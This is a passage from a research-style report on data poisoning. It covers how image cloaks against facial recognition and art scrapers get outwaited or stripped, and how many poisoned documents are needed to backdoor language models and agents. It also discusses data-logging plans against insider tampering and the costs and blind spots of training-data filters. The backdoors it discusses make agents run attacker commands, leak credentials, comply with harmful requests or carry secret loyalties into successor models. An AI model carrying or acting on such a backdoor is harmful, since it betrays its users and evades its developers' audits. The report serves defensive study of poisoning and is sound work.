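The tools worked well against the models their designers had in mind, but waiting for new models was enough to beat them. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021, the same month as OpenAI's CLIP, and largely failed against CLIP once the researchers had adapted it to faces. The adapted CLIP correctly identified people in 84% of photos protected by LowKey, compared with about 92% of unprotected photos, so LowKey had some effect but gave people little privacy.

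The row with mixed photos shows why an update doesn't help. A stronger version of Fawkes came out in April 2021 and fooled Celeb1M every time, but by then people had downloaded the tool 500,000 times. Anyone who had posted photos altered with the old version before switching to the new one could still be recognized from the old photos.

The researchers also tested whether alterations generally stop working as models improve. They altered ordinary images to fool four image classifiers from around 2015. These classifiers' top five guesses included the right object for 93% of the original images but none of the altered ones. A model from December 2015 was right on 36% of the same altered images, and one from October 2020 was right on 86%. None of the later models had been trained to resist the alterations.

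A company that adapts doesn't have to wait. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photos of 265 people and trained WebFace to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. Its error rate for other people who used the tools then fell to that of the average user. They also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the altered photos for either tool, with almost no false alarms. But this depended on training with the right tool, because a detector trained only on LowKey caught just 44% of the photos altered with Fawkes. A tool that altered each person's photos in a different, secret way might defeat a company that adapts, though the researchers knew of no such tool and thought a company could still beat it by waiting.

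The experiments used tidy photos of celebrities and only one attacker at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But they also assumed that the attacker had altered every photo, and the protection is much weaker if even one unaltered photo is online. Most people already have unaltered photos online, and a company can choose to use only photos from before the first tools for altering them appeared. The conclusion about facial recognition therefore seems likely to hold.

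### Cloaks for artists

Artists are also the attackers when they use similar tools, often called cloaks, against image generators. Glaze makes small changes to an artwork so that a model trained on it fails to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to corrupt what a model learns about a whole subject, such as dogs or castles.

After researchers found ways to remove Glaze's changes to images, its makers released version 2.1, which they said resisted those methods better. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results with a removal tool trained on version 2.1. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that removes both Glaze's and Nightshade's changes. According to the University of Cambridge, the tool detects an altered image, uses publicly available examples to learn what the alterations look like, and removes them. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images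 without flagging any clean ones.

By 2026, removal no longer required a special tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that general image-editing models could strip a wide range of protections, including Mist, another cloak for artists, which LightShed handled badly in their tests. Nobody had designed these models to remove cloaks, so a company that had kept its cloaked images and waited would have got a removal tool without having to develop one. The researchers also redesigned one scheme, which protects photos of faces from manipulation, using knowledge of the editing model that would be used against it, but only 17% of the images in a small test stayed protected.

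Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* that the same cloak at the same strength protects some artworks far better than others. Their software predicts how well each option will protect a given artwork before the artist commits to one, and picks the weakest that should be enough. In one comparison, this cut the share of inadequately protected artworks from 17.8% to 3.8%, with alterations no more visible on average. But for many of the artworks, no cloak worked when the imitator first ran a strong removal method. Artists can also check their protection only against methods that already exist.

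Artists can still succeed when developers detect their poisoned images. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that if developers discard the images they detect, the tool works as a "do-not-train" filter, which is what many artists wanted in the first place. The artists lose only if developers can clean the images and train on them anyway, as LightShed and the newer editing models may allow.

### Why a backdoor is harder to outwait

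A photo cloak has to work against every future model, but a backdoor only has to work from the model's release until someone discovers it, which greatly weakens the comparison between them.

Suppose that in each case a working defense arrives after six months. Someone who wanted ten years of anonymity has had only six months of it, and may lose even that, because a company that kept its camera footage can run the new model on it. But if an attacker has spent those six months using a backdoored coding model to put security flaws into other companies' software, the developer can withdraw the model, but the flaws remain and the attacker still has whatever they stole.

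The same point holds when the time of discovery is uncertain. If the defender has a 10% chance of finding a working defense in any given month, the chance that an attack lasts six months is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

The chance that the photo cloak lasts ten years is about three in a million. But a defender who is certain to beat the cloak eventually will still fail about half the time to stop a backdoor that its owner needs for only six months. If the defense arrives before release, the attacker gets nothing, so extra time helps the developer much more before release than after it.

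Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a widely used coding model and nobody notices for nine months. By then companies have used the model to write nearly all their new code, and they have to replace that code because they can't tell which parts are safe. The scenario assumes that the whole economy relies on very few models, so the damage in a real case might be much smaller, but repairing it would still take more than correcting the model.

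The harm could also pass to later models. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, worries about attackers who give a model a secret loyalty. If that model helps build its successors, it could tamper with their training to give them the same loyalty. Removing the loyalty from the first model would then be too late. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams.

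Some backdoors do have to last. An intelligence agency that saves one for a future war needs it to survive years of new audits, and probably several replacements of the model. The agency is in much the same position as the person who wants to stay anonymous for ten years.

A facial recognition company can refuse to train on new photos because old ones are still good enough. A developer of language models can do this only for a while, since a model trained only on old text won't know about current events or software. The developer has to keep accepting new text before it has a defense against whatever that text contains.

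Newer models also resisted the altered photos without being designed to, probably because the alterations exploited quirks of older models. Poisoned text can work differently, by teaching an association that any capable model could learn. In the *Agentic Backdoors* experiments described earlier, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they used poisoned comments to make models favor one company over another. The effect on newly pretrained models was about the same at every size, but after post-training on clean data the larger models kept less of it. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40%, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. A developer who waits can reasonably hope for better ways to find poison, but not for immunity in the next model.

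### What the defender can still look at

A retroactive defense also requires the defender to have kept the data. The facial recognition companies had the old photos on file, but an AI developer may not have a complete record of what went into a model, especially if someone inside the company wanted to leave something out.

Forethought distinguishes three levels of security, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

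| | What the company does | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Logs all training data so that nobody can alter the record, audits the model, and prevents anyone from swapping it | All the training data, and the model that people actually use |
| Plan B | Audits the model and prevents swaps | The model that people actually use, and whatever data the company happened to keep |
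| Plan C | Audits the model | A model that may not be the one people use |

Under Plan C, an attacker with enough access doesn't need to poison anything. They can train a disloyal model separately and put it in place of the one that passed the audit. The defender moves second but inspects a different model from the one that gets used. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that this was the situation at the leading AI companies.

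Plan B closes that route, usually by computing a short fingerprint of the approved model and checking that the model in use has the same one. But suppose an insider adds a few hundred poisoned examples during post-training and leaves no record of them. If the developer searches its archive with a filter invented a year later, it will find only clean data, which may falsely reassure it. The developer can still question the model and examine its internals, but the insider may have practiced against the same audit that the model will face.

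Plan A puts the insider back in the position of an ordinary poisoner. They can still add poison, but the record of it remains, possibly with the name of the person who approved it, and can be checked with any detection method developed later. This might deter an insider who expects detection to improve. Forethought thinks the defender would have a strong advantage under Plan A, and regards Plan B as a stopgap at best. It would still put about 55% of research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, partly because companies are more likely to be relying on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

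To keep such a record, according to Banerjee and Aarne, the company would put the data on storage that allows no changes after writing, note where each item came from and how software had processed it, and require several people to approve any change to a dataset. It would also recompute fingerprints of the files from time to time, since even a small alteration changes the fingerprint. The approvals matter because, as they point out, senior executives can often override a company's security controls. The record also has to cover every route by which data can reach the model, because even an accurate log is incomplete if someone can train on files that bypass it.

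Anthropic has taken some steps from Plan C toward Plan A. By October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The prototype is meant to counter attackers who modify a model after training, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety targets. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of tampering. These records would help investigators, but Plan A requires the training data itself.

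Keeping data doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it. For a time Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data for conflicts with the principles it wants Claude to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Stopping may have been sensible. The checks were not meant to find poisoned data, and a sample can easily miss a few hundred bad items in a large dataset.

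## How much poison an attack needs as training sets grow

Searching for a few hundred bad items is worthwhile only if that many can do harm. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. If attacks need a fixed share, the growth of training sets protects the defender, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 6 million such documents.

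If attacks need a fixed number of documents instead, the attacker's task stays the same as the dataset grows, while the defender's gets harder. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the defender reads a million at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned document is about 22%. If the dataset grows to 10 billion documents and still contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

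### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested these two possibilities by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The amount of clean data increased in proportion to model size, reaching 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times to allow for chance.

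To measure how well the gibberish backdoor worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Anthropic's published graphs show that they affected the smallest model least. If the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the training data, it should have been far weaker on the largest model.

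A second set of experiments used Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also added poison at three points in Pythia's original training, including one about a quarter of the way through and one almost at the end. The model learned the backdoor from about the same amount of poison each time, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not make it more resistant.

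These results are strong evidence about simple backdoors in models of this size. But producing gibberish is harmless and probably easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass a model's safety training. The main experiments also tested models before any post-training, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Other researchers can study pretraining backdoors in the models released with *Gaperon* (2025), whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers that make the models switch languages.

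### Fixed numbers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, as developers do in post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. These examples made up at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

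They also taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results. With *p* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the success rate was approximately

0.86 × *n*⁻ʳ, where *r* = 0.86ᵖ

Each additional poisoned example reduces *r* by 14%, and as *r* approaches zero, the size of the dataset stops mattering. According to this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers are not very reliable outside the range they tested.

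The required number of poisoned examples can be much larger for other behaviors. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an AI agent send its user's credentials to an outsider. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs with the same mix of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

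Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but the attack needed roughly ten times as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch languages. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the harmfulness of the behavior may explain only part of the gap.

### Attacks that do depend on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to worry about the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data, *ε*, increased. The damage roughly followed a power law:

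damage ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

If the amount of poison stays fixed while the clean data grows tenfold, *ε* falls to about a tenth. The damage then falls to about a tenth if the exponent *a* is 1, and to about a third if *a* is 0.5. Halder and colleagues found that both *C* and *a* changed with model size and over the course of training, so no single exponent describes every model. But adding clean data weakens this kind of attack whenever *a* is positive.

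A likely reason for the difference is that clean text directly counteracts general damage, since every ordinary sentence trains the model to predict ordinary sentences. But clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response to that trigger that the model learned from the poison.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical account of why backdoors survive dilution so well. They use a very simple classifier to work out how strong, and therefore how conspicuous, a trigger must be as the poisoned share of the training data shrinks. If the classifier can only reweight features it already has, cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times as strong. If it can learn new features, as modern networks do, it learns one that detects the trigger, so the trigger needs to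 be only 10 times as strong. Adding clean data still makes the attack somewhat harder in this model, so the theory supports a weak dependence on the poisoned share rather than a strictly fixed number of poisoned examples.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors*, the study in which poison survived clean post-training, tested a much more harmful behavior. The study turned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters into agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent would issue a command to download and run a program the attacker chose.

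The largest model's success rate of about 92% is the share of test prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the command appeared about 51% of the time. The table gives both figures for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its post-training. The "ordinary" trigger is text that might naturally occur on a target's computer, and the "rare" trigger is an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to get the agent to read.

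| Poisoned share of pretraining data | Trigger | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Hits per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.1% | Rare | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | Rare | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Rare | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.00005% (250 documents) | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Using 2,500 documents probably doesn't work better than using 50,000, and the researchers attribute the apparent difference to chance.

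They justify the lenient way of counting by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker would accept any victim. But a rate of 0.07% means about one success in 1,400 attempts, which is of little use to someone trying to break into a particular company, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the trigger.

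With little poison, the attack worked much less well than in the 250-document study. Poisoning with 2,500 documents produced a backdoor that hardly ever worked, and 250 documents produced none in any of the five runs that used that number, which covered all three model sizes. The gap is smaller when measured in tokens, because the poisoned documents were much shorter than those in the earlier study. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total and the earlier study's 250 contained about 420,000, so a similar amount of poisoned text still achieved far less.

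Despite this, the number of documents needed for a harmful backdoor may stay constant as the dataset grows, but be much larger than 250, as the *SilentCall* results suggest for fine-tuning. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same number of documents in datasets of different sizes and repeat each run several times. *Agentic Backdoors* comes closest, with one run at each of three model sizes, all using the rare trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents. By the 32-attempt measure, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one, trained on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest, trained on 100 billion. Neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of poisoned documents would explain this pattern. Much of it could be chance, since success rates in three runs of the middle model with identical settings elsewhere in the study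 ranged from 24% to 84%.

Larger models seem easier to poison. With 0.1% poison and the ordinary trigger, success by the same measure rose from 13% to 52% to 93% across three models of increasing size. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each. If the trend continues, very large models may need less poison than these experiments suggest.

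The attacker's skill in writing the poisoned documents also matters. The researchers tried two methods, and the figures above are for the better one. With the same amount of poison, the other reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. Any estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs is therefore based on the best method tried so far, and could fall if someone finds a better one.

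The number of documents needed matters a great deal to an outsider, who has to plant them on web pages. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to try about 190,000 pages, and one who needs 2,500 has to try about 1.9 million. The 0.1% poison rate in *Agentic Backdoors* corresponds to about 500,000 documents, which would take nearly 400 million pages. Graf and colleagues thought that automated posting could reach up to a million pages, so an outsider could plant enough documents for the simple backdoor but probably not for the reliable version of the harmful one. A supplier doesn't have this problem if the developer uses its dataset unfiltered, because every poisoned document gets into the training data.

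### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data. When they fine-tuned Llama, a backdoor planted at the start had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

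They also tried a stand-in for safety training, using examples in which the model answered German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. But the examples taught almost the opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't be sure of including the right ones.

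Ordinary post-training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning affected how models responded to harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes.

In *Agentic Backdoors*, clean preference training had almost no effect on the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% before that stage, 91.3% after it, and 92.7% after a final stage of practice on command-line tasks. Preference training may have had so little effect because it dealt with harmful conversations, while the backdoor affected which command the model ran. The researchers suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it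 learned from the poison.

The first stage of post-training made this backdoor much more effective. The success rate averaged only 30% right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Clean examples then taught it that format, and the rate rose to 92%. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could have seriously underestimated the danger.

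### Clean data mixed with the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing clean data with the poison can make a backdoor work better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

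The same thing happened, less dramatically, with a harmful trait. A model trained only on poisoned examples, which showed a model gaming its tests, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only 20% of a dataset of the same size was poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model connect the trait with the trigger.

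The effect depends heavily on the kind of clean data. When general instructions and answers replaced the similar clean examples, they had no such effect in the German experiment and only a small one in the experiment with the harmful trait. All the language experiments involved fine-tuning small models, so nobody yet knows whether clean web text can strengthen poison in pretraining. But developers often combine similar examples from several suppliers in post-training. A developer who tests one supplier's batch by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the other suppliers' examples.

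*SilentCall* points to another way clean data can help the attacker, by keeping the backdoor from activating until the trigger appears, which makes it harder to notice. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

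The attacks in both studies still needed a minimum amount of poison. Even with 100,000 similar clean examples to help it, Qwen3-8B learned to answer in German only when the data included about 500 poisoned ones. A defender therefore has more to gain from removing poisoned examples than from diluting them with clean ones.

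## Filtering very large training sets

Developers already filter training data extensively for reasons unrelated to attackers. The table lists the main kinds of filter, roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Filter | Poison it might catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source lists | Anything from a site the developer knows to be hostile | Almost nothing |
| Duplicate removal | The same text posted many times | Low |
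| Quality rules and scores | Crude poison, such as gibberish | Low |
| Small classifiers | Poison that resembles examples the developer already has | Usually a small fraction of the cost of training |
| Larger models reading suspect items | Poison that only a careful reader would notice | Too high to use on every document |

Blocking a source works no matter how well the attacker writes, as long as the developer knows about the source. Zhang and colleagues found anti-AI material in Common Crawl from three sites that people had named on Reddit, but 88.5% of the material they found came from two other sites that weren't named in any of the Reddit posts they collected. Poison can also appear on sites the developer wants to keep. For comment sections, Graf and colleagues suggest removing the comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or comparing successive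 copies of a page and distrusting new text.

Duplicate removal mainly stops careless attackers. One of the sites named on Reddit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 stored pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and all 14 of its stored pages were different.

Quality filters remove far more. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality model passed 47.1% of the pages that remained. But these filters select pages by how they are written, which is a weak sign of whether someone has poisoned them. Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through the filters used to build three public datasets, and the table shows how much of each kind survived.

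| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The raw pages often failed the filters partly because most of them were not in English. Documentation is a more informative comparison, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. FineWeb's filters kept Poison Fountain's text far more often than real documentation. DCLM's filters removed almost all the poison, but they also removed almost everything else. When run on its own, DCLM's quality model rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

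A larger model can check whether a document makes sense, but it may not do this well. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models written criteria for spotting Poison Fountain's errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. Stronger models would probably do better.

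Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. A faithful rewrite preserves a page's claims, including false ones.

### 250 poisoned documents in a billion

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate runs on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. It would catch about 225 of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag about a million clean ones.

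| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 |
| Clean | about 1 million | about 999 million |

Only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. The filter is quite accurate, but clean documents are so common that even a tiny error rate produces a million false alarms. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take one person about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. A large company could hire a hundred people and finish in a month, but reviewers who read thousands of clean documents for every poisoned one would probably miss many of the poisoned ones.

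The developer doesn't need to know which flagged documents are poisoned, because it can delete all of them and lose only 0.1% of its data. Only about one in 4,400 of the deleted documents is poisoned, but the harmless web pages are usually easy to replace. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant even a simple backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

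Deleting flagged documents also remains effective as datasets grow. With ten billion documents and the same 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 44,000 is poisoned, but the developer still loses 0.1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents behind. A developer who relies on reading random samples finds a tenth as many poisoned documents in the larger dataset for the same amount of reading. Filtering a larger dataset takes more computing, but so does training on it.

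Developers can probably delete much more than 0.1% of their training data without much harm to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed 8.4% of their pretraining documents to try to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The model's average score on general tests fell by only about half a percentage point. A developer willing to delete that much could set a poison filter to flag even slightly suspicious documents, so that it would catch a larger share of the poison.

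### Where deletion is expensive

The average false positive rate can hide heavy losses in particular kinds of text. Suppose a training set of a billion documents includes 100,000 in a rare language, and a filter that tends to flag unusual text removes 20% of them. The developer loses 20,000 documents that may be impossible to replace, but they make up only 0.002% of the dataset. Rare languages may also attract attackers, since a given amount of poison makes up a larger share of the text in a language with little text online, as Graf and colleagues point out.

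Technical text has a similar problem, as the documentation in Zhang and colleagues' test showed. A filter for malicious commands would probably flag installation guides, because they also contain instructions to download and run programs. It would probably flag malware reports and research on poisoning too. A model trained without any of these would be less useful to the people who defend computers. A developer could exempt such text from the filter, but would then need another way to check it.

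Post-training datasets have far fewer examples than pretraining datasets, though each example costs more to replace. If the same filter runs on 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it flags 225 poisoned examples and about 100 clean ones. One person could read all of these flagged examples in a day, so human review is practical for post-training data, though not for pretraining data.

### How many documents the attacker must post

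Filtering can also make an attack more expensive. If an attack needs 250 documents to survive, and the filter catches each one independently with recall *r*, the attacker has to post

250 / (1 − *r*)

For an average of 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering, the attacker must post 2,500 if the filter's recall is 90%, and 25,000 if it is 99%. An attacker who posts exactly that many will fall short of 250 survivors about half the time. With 90% recall, posting about 2,800 documents would make success very likely.

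Each additional percentage point of recall increases the number of documents an attacker must plant by more than the last. Going from 50% to 60% raises the number from 500 to 625, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 12,500 to 25,000. This effect also multiplies the attacker's existing losses. For planted comments, an extra filter with 90% recall would raise the number of pages an attacker has to try from about 190,000 to 1.9 million, provided it caught documents that survive the existing filters as often as it caught others.

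All of this assumes that the filter catches each poisoned document independently. Suppose instead that it has 90% recall because it catches every document in nine of ten styles of poison and none in the tenth. An attacker who picks one style at random and posts 250 documents has a 10% chance that all of them survive. With independent detection, about 25 would survive on average, and there would be essentially no chance of getting all 250 through. An attacker who knows which style the filter misses needs to post only 250 documents, because all of them will survive despite the 90% recall.

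Treating poisoned documents as independent is a poor assumption, because the same person or program usually writes them all for the same purpose. If the documents share a feature that the filter misses, they all get through. As in the two-detector game, the filter's recall on the kind of poison it handles worst matters more than its average recall.

The same issue arises when developers combine filters. Two filters with 90% recall together catch 99% of the poison if their misses are unrelated, but only 90% if they miss the same documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to remove harmful information about weapons of mass destruction. Adding a list of dangerous names to a trained classifier did not consistently improve the results, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the documents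 containing those names. Filters that rely on different evidence, such as a document's source and its content, seem more likely to make different mistakes.

### The price of reading everything

Instead of relying on cheap filters, a developer could have a language model read every document. Suppose the training set has 15 trillion tokens and a small model costs 5 cents per million tokens. Reading the whole set once then costs

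15,000,000 × $0.05 = $750,000

The true cost would be somewhat higher, because the model also has to read its instructions along with each document.

Whether $750,000 is a lot depends on the model the developer is training. By the usual approximation, which O'Brien and colleagues also use, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. If the model that reads has *R* parameters and the model in training has *M*, then

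cost of reading / cost of training ≈ *R* / (3*M*)

Using a model to filter the training set adds about 0.3% to the computation needed for training if the filtering model is one hundredth the size of the new model, and a third if it is the same size.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on those 15 trillion tokens would take about 18 million chip-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $36 million, and having the small model read all the tokens would add about 2%. Filtering would be an even smaller share of the developer's total spending on the model, which includes more than the final training run.

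Reading the data is more expensive, relative to training, for small developers. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens in about 15,600 chip-hours, which comes to about $31,000 at the same rate. Reading the data at 5 cents per million tokens would cost $27,500, nearly as much.

A strong model might cost $3 per million tokens. At that price, using it to check all 15 trillion tokens would cost $45 million, more than the estimated cost of training. If the small model passes on only the most suspicious 1%, checking that portion with the strong model would cost $450,000. However, any poison that the small model fails to flag never reaches the strong model.

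A developer may also want to search all the old data again whenever someone discovers a new kind of poison, and each search could cost another $750,000. For a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training, telling the model what to look for is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Filters for a known topic

The best evidence that pretraining filters work comes from attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents using a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest, while the milder version used a small classifier to select which of them to keep.

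In tests, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, and about half of the documents it flagged were relevant. That second figure would be much lower on the open web, because the topic is rarer there than in the tests, where it accounted for more than a third of the documents in one set. But deleting irrelevant documents did little damage here.

The strict filter worked well. On one set of questions about the dangerous material, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training on the topic as models protected by existing post-training methods.

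O'Brien and colleagues calculate that building and running the version with the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. More than two thirds of that went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer would not have to repeat for every dataset. In practice, filtering may take up a larger share of hardware time. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours. That is nearly a fifth of the chip-hours used to train one model, probably because filtering used its chips much less efficiently than training did.

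Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got more modest results. Their filter reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't show which filter was better.

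Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in tests can do badly in use. They compared six methods on AI-written test documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller classifier that had scored almost as well. When they added Sonnet as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents. A developer who tests a poison filter on made-up poison could be misled in the same way.

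Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left it about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with one thirtieth of the computation. Removing words and phrases left it about as good as one trained on unfiltered data with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

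Token filtering could also be useful against poison, because a developer could remove a planted comment and keep the rest of the page. But it depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing far more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. Their warning is more plausible because some poisoning attacks need only a few hundred documents.

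### Filters for unknown poison

All three of these projects filtered for a topic chosen in advance. O'Brien and colleagues had more than 24,000 papers on the biology they wanted to remove and 66,000 on biology they wanted to keep, so they could train a classifier to tell them apart. A developer that doesn't already know about a poisoning attack can't assemble a similar collection, because it doesn't know the trigger, the behavior or even the subject.

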